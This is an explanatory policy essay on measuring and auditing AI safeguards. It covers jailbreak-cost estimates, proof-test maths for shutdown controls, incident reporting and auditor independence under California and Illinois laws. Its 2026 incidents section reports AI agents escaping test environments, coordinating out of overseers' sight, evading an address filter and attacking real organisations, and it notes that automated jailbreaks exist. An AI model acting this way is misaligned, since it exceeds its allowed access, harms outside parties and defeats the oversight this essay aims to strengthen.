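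FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but that an attacker could get past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. FAR.AI has also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, so legislators could start from it without requiring untried measures.

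"Held" means that FAR.AI's testers did not get past the safeguards, but AISI's record suggests that people with more time might. Automation could also reduce the skilled work needed to do so. In February 2026 AISI reported an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Seven hours is not long for a determined group, and only one person has to do the work if others can copy the result. An expert also works much faster than a novice would. The time experts need is therefore most useful for comparing systems, and a regulator should also ask how quickly the company repairs a weakness after learning of it. A system that takes experts seven hours to defeat but stays unrepaired for three months may protect the public less than one that takes them an hour and is repaired the next day.

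### What nobody has measured

None of these tests measures how much harm safeguards prevent in the world. Bengio and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that important evidence was still missing on how well safeguards work in practice. They blamed how quickly companies develop and release models, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect data systematically.

Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent, but in their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Nobody can calculate how much harm safeguards prevent without a figure for the harm that occurs with them in place and an estimate of what would occur without them.

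The time AISI's experts take to defeat a safeguard doesn't show how much harm it prevents. AISI points out that getting a model to comply with a harmful request does not show that its answer was correct or that a novice could use it. A safeguard might stop most casual misuse even if experts can defeat it in ten minutes. If the same information is available elsewhere, a safeguard might make no difference even if it withstands experts for a day.

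An operator introducing a new filter for spam or scams could measure the filter's effect itself by applying it first to a randomly chosen half of its accounts, then comparing victims' complaints across the two groups after a month. This would be unacceptable for weapons or child abuse, where the operator shouldn't withhold protection from anyone for an experiment, so the evidence for those harms will probably remain indirect.

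### Proof tests for controls that people rarely use

When a filter that handles thousands of requests an hour breaks, staff can find out early. If it normally blocks 200 requests an hour and suddenly blocks none, an alarm can alert them. A broken shutdown control can go unnoticed because the control does nothing on an ordinary day, whether it works or not.

Engineers look for hidden faults with proof tests, planned trials that show whether a rarely used safeguard still works. If faults occur at random, a fault is equally likely to start at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. With λ faults a year and *T* years between tests,

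average unavailability ≈ λ × *T* ÷ 2

Unavailability is the fraction of time that the control would fail if needed. For a control that develops one fault every four years, λ is 0.25 faults per year.

| Time between tests | Average unavailability |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5% |
| 3 months | 3.1% |
| 1 month | 1.0% |
| 1 week | 0.2% |

If tested yearly, this control would fail in about one emergency out of eight. (The formula slightly overstates the failure rate for long intervals. An exact calculation gives 11.5%.) Testing monthly lowers the rate to about one in a hundred without any change to the control. A law that requires a shutdown control but sets no testing schedule therefore leaves out much of what determines whether the control will work.

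Very frequent tests have a cost if the control is out of service while they run. Suppose each test takes two hours. Daily testing would then make the control unavailable for a twelfth of the time, which is worse than testing once every six months. If a test takes τ years, total unavailability is lowest when

*T* = √(2τ ÷ λ)

If a test takes two hours and a fault occurs once every four years, this gives a test interval of about 16 days, and the control is unavailable for a total of 1.1% of the time. An operator with a spare control that can take over during the test could test more often.

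The quality of a test can matter more than its frequency. Suppose a monthly test finds only 80% of faults, because it checks that the control service receives a stop command but not that the agents stop. The remaining faults stay hidden until the company's full drill, held once every four years. The faults the monthly test can find contribute about 0.8% to unavailability, and the others contribute 10%. The total is close to 11%, which is hardly better than a thorough test once a year would achieve. A good programme would combine quick monthly checks with a full drill at least yearly, which would reduce the total to about 3% in this example.

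The formula also assumes that faults occur at a steady rate, as they roughly do in valves and sensors, but software tends to break when somebody changes it. If the company updates its system weekly, one fault every four years means about one faulty release in 200. A proof test after every release would find such a fault within minutes. Knight Capital's old code sat unused for years after a change broke it, and a test after that change might have revealed the problem.

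A company with two independent ways to stop its system should test them on different days. If each develops a fault once every four years on average and is tested yearly, both are out of order at once about 2.1% of the time with same-day tests, and about 1.3% with tests six months apart. Separate dates also make it less likely that one technician will make the same mistake on both, a common-cause failure.

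Operators can test AI safeguards without interrupting users. They can send a request that they know is forbidden through the live filter every hour, or exceed a rate limit from a test account. They can revoke a test agent's credentials and confirm that the credentials no longer work. Stopping one small group of servers each month, while other servers take over the work, would test most of a shutdown procedure.

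### The agent incidents of 2026

Accidents in 2026 showed how poorly some of the best-resourced organisations had tested their containment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The better-documented cases involved ordinary barriers, such as network isolation and limits on internet access.

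| Operator | What failed | What the operator changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Isolation of agents in a cybersecurity test | Paused part of its training for two weeks |
| Anthropic, from April | Misconfigured test environments | Halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| AISI, reported in August | Loose limits on agents' internet access | Tightened access and added live monitoring |
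| OpenAI, September | A filter on internet addresses | Stopped the training run, then paused other work on its most capable models |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. An automatic alarm triggered by any communication between the agents could have gone off long before the attack began.

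Anthropic's problem stayed out of public view for longer. Anadolu Agency reported that the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest from April. A simple proof test might have prevented some of the breaches. Before each run, a script inside the test environment could try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it succeeded. The script would check only the routes it tried, so an agent might still find another.

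AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used this access against real systems, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations and promised tighter internet controls, monitoring during evaluations, and a review of how it designs them. It had resumed most evaluation work by 1 October. AISI is an expert government tester and still needed these changes, which suggests that an ordinary company's first safety plan will have gaps too.

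In OpenAI's September case, an agent got past a filter on internet addresses during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. The company had already tightened its controls after July, but those changes did not prevent this.

Testers sometimes switch safeguards off to find out what a model does without them. In simulations that The Next Web reported in September, AISI disabled OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers and found that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. An operator who relies on safeguards outside the model to prevent such behaviour has a strong reason to detect a failure within minutes.

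These cases came mostly from tests and training runs, where companies give agents unusual freedom and the safeguards were voluntary. They are therefore weak evidence of how often legally required safeguards would fail in a product in public use, but better evidence of how long failures can go unnoticed, since that doesn't depend on whether a law required the safeguard.

### Incident reports

When companies must report incidents, one company's failure can prompt others to check for the same fault. The reporting deadlines in California and New York apply to serious events, but a safeguard can fail many times before it causes one. A regulator could also ask companies to report briefly whenever they find a required safeguard switched off or broken, and to say how long it had been that way. Fault rates are needed for the proof-test formula, but nobody has published them for AI safeguards. These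 short reports would supply them over a few years.

Companies may hesitate to report faults if every report could lead to a fine. Legislators could exempt from fines any fault that a company finds through its own tests and repairs promptly, while punishing companies that conceal faults. The exemption should not cover a company that keeps reporting the same fault.

Regulators would also need a way to sort the reports, and a scale that AI companies are drafting to grade techniques that defeat safeguards could help. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale's baseline moves as other tools improve, so the same technique could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group behind the draft, is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

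California's November report proposes adding an investigation after every emergency shutdown. The state's Office of Emergency Services would identify lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Also investigating companies' own shutdowns would produce far more lessons, since state orders should be rare.

### Audit laws in California and Illinois

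Reports depend on a company noticing its faults and admitting them. California's two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, prepare for audits by outsiders, though neither requires a company to hire an auditor. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 deals with what auditors should test. Governor Newsom has told state agencies to speed up work on both.

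*SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes the bill of that name as it stood on 1 July, before the governor signed it. A seven-member commission, due by July 2027, would write two levels of standards. The lower level would establish whether a system meets state law. The higher level would be for systems that substantially exceed the law. Only auditors with proven expertise, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, could qualify to assess systems against the higher level. Failing a standard would not by itself make a company liable for damages. In a lawsuit over harm, a court could consider that an audit had taken place, but the audit would not settle the case.

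This lets careful companies prove that they do more than the law requires, which partly answers the worry that companies will treat the legal minimum as all they need to do. It doesn't address companies that would rather not know whether their safeguards work. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-member commission can't have the expertise to set standards for fields from healthcare to transport. The committee suggested that working groups draft standards for individual fields, which seems a reasonable answer if the commission has enough staff.

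Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The legislature passed the bill in spring 2026 with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Governor J. B. Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. The auditor gets access to all the material reasonably needed and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has departed from the law's requirements and how good its internal controls are. State officials can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

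The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer has followed the bill, including the requirement that developers follow their own published frameworks, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would also have auditors judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, and would require audits twice a year.

A yearly audit is also far too infrequent to be the proof test for a shutdown control. With yearly audits, the control that breaks once every four years would be unavailable 12.5% of the time, as calculated above. With twice-yearly audits, it would be unavailable about 6% of the time. The auditor should instead examine the company's records of its own monthly tests and repeat a random sample of those tests. If 59 randomly chosen records are all accurate, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the records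 are wrong.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

An auditor whose income comes from a few AI companies has a reason not to upset them. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. An auditor could yield to this pressure without lying, for example by accepting a narrower test, describing a serious fault in mild words or giving the company another month to fix it.

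Accountants face the same conflict, and a two-year study of pollution audits at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests how much it can matter. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

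California's November report recommends part of this approach. The state would license auditors, could revoke the licences of those who lacked independence or expertise, and would consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Auditors would have to give regulators their findings without redactions, which would make it harder to soften a conclusion in the published version. Rechecking a random sample of audits, as the Gujarat experiment did, would be a valuable addition, because auditors who expect their work to be checked risk more by overlooking a fault.

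Under Anthropic's own proposal, published in June, evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and would generally be free to publish their findings, except for confidential information. Anthropic also suggests government or pooled funding. But the developer would still hire the evaluator, so it could replace one it found too critical unless another rule prevented this.

Another idea is to place outside auditors permanently inside the companies. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) listed this among the options that California's experts would consider. An auditor who works beside the engineers every day would notice a disabled safeguard much sooner than one who visits yearly. But auditors would also make friends at the company and might hope for a job there, which could bias their judgment. Regularly rotating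 auditors between companies and barring them from joining a company soon after auditing it would reduce that risk, though they would know less about each company's systems.

The shortage of qualified auditors limits all of these remedies. Business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". Random assignment does little to keep auditors independent if only three organisations can do the work and two have recently advised the company. A government body such as AISI doesn't depend on fees, but companies have largely given it access to their systems through voluntary agreements, so it too has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

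California may decide some of this soon. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he leaves office. On that schedule, legislators would have to decide within weeks who assigns and pays the auditors, though the commission that is supposed to write the audit standards need not exist until July 2027.
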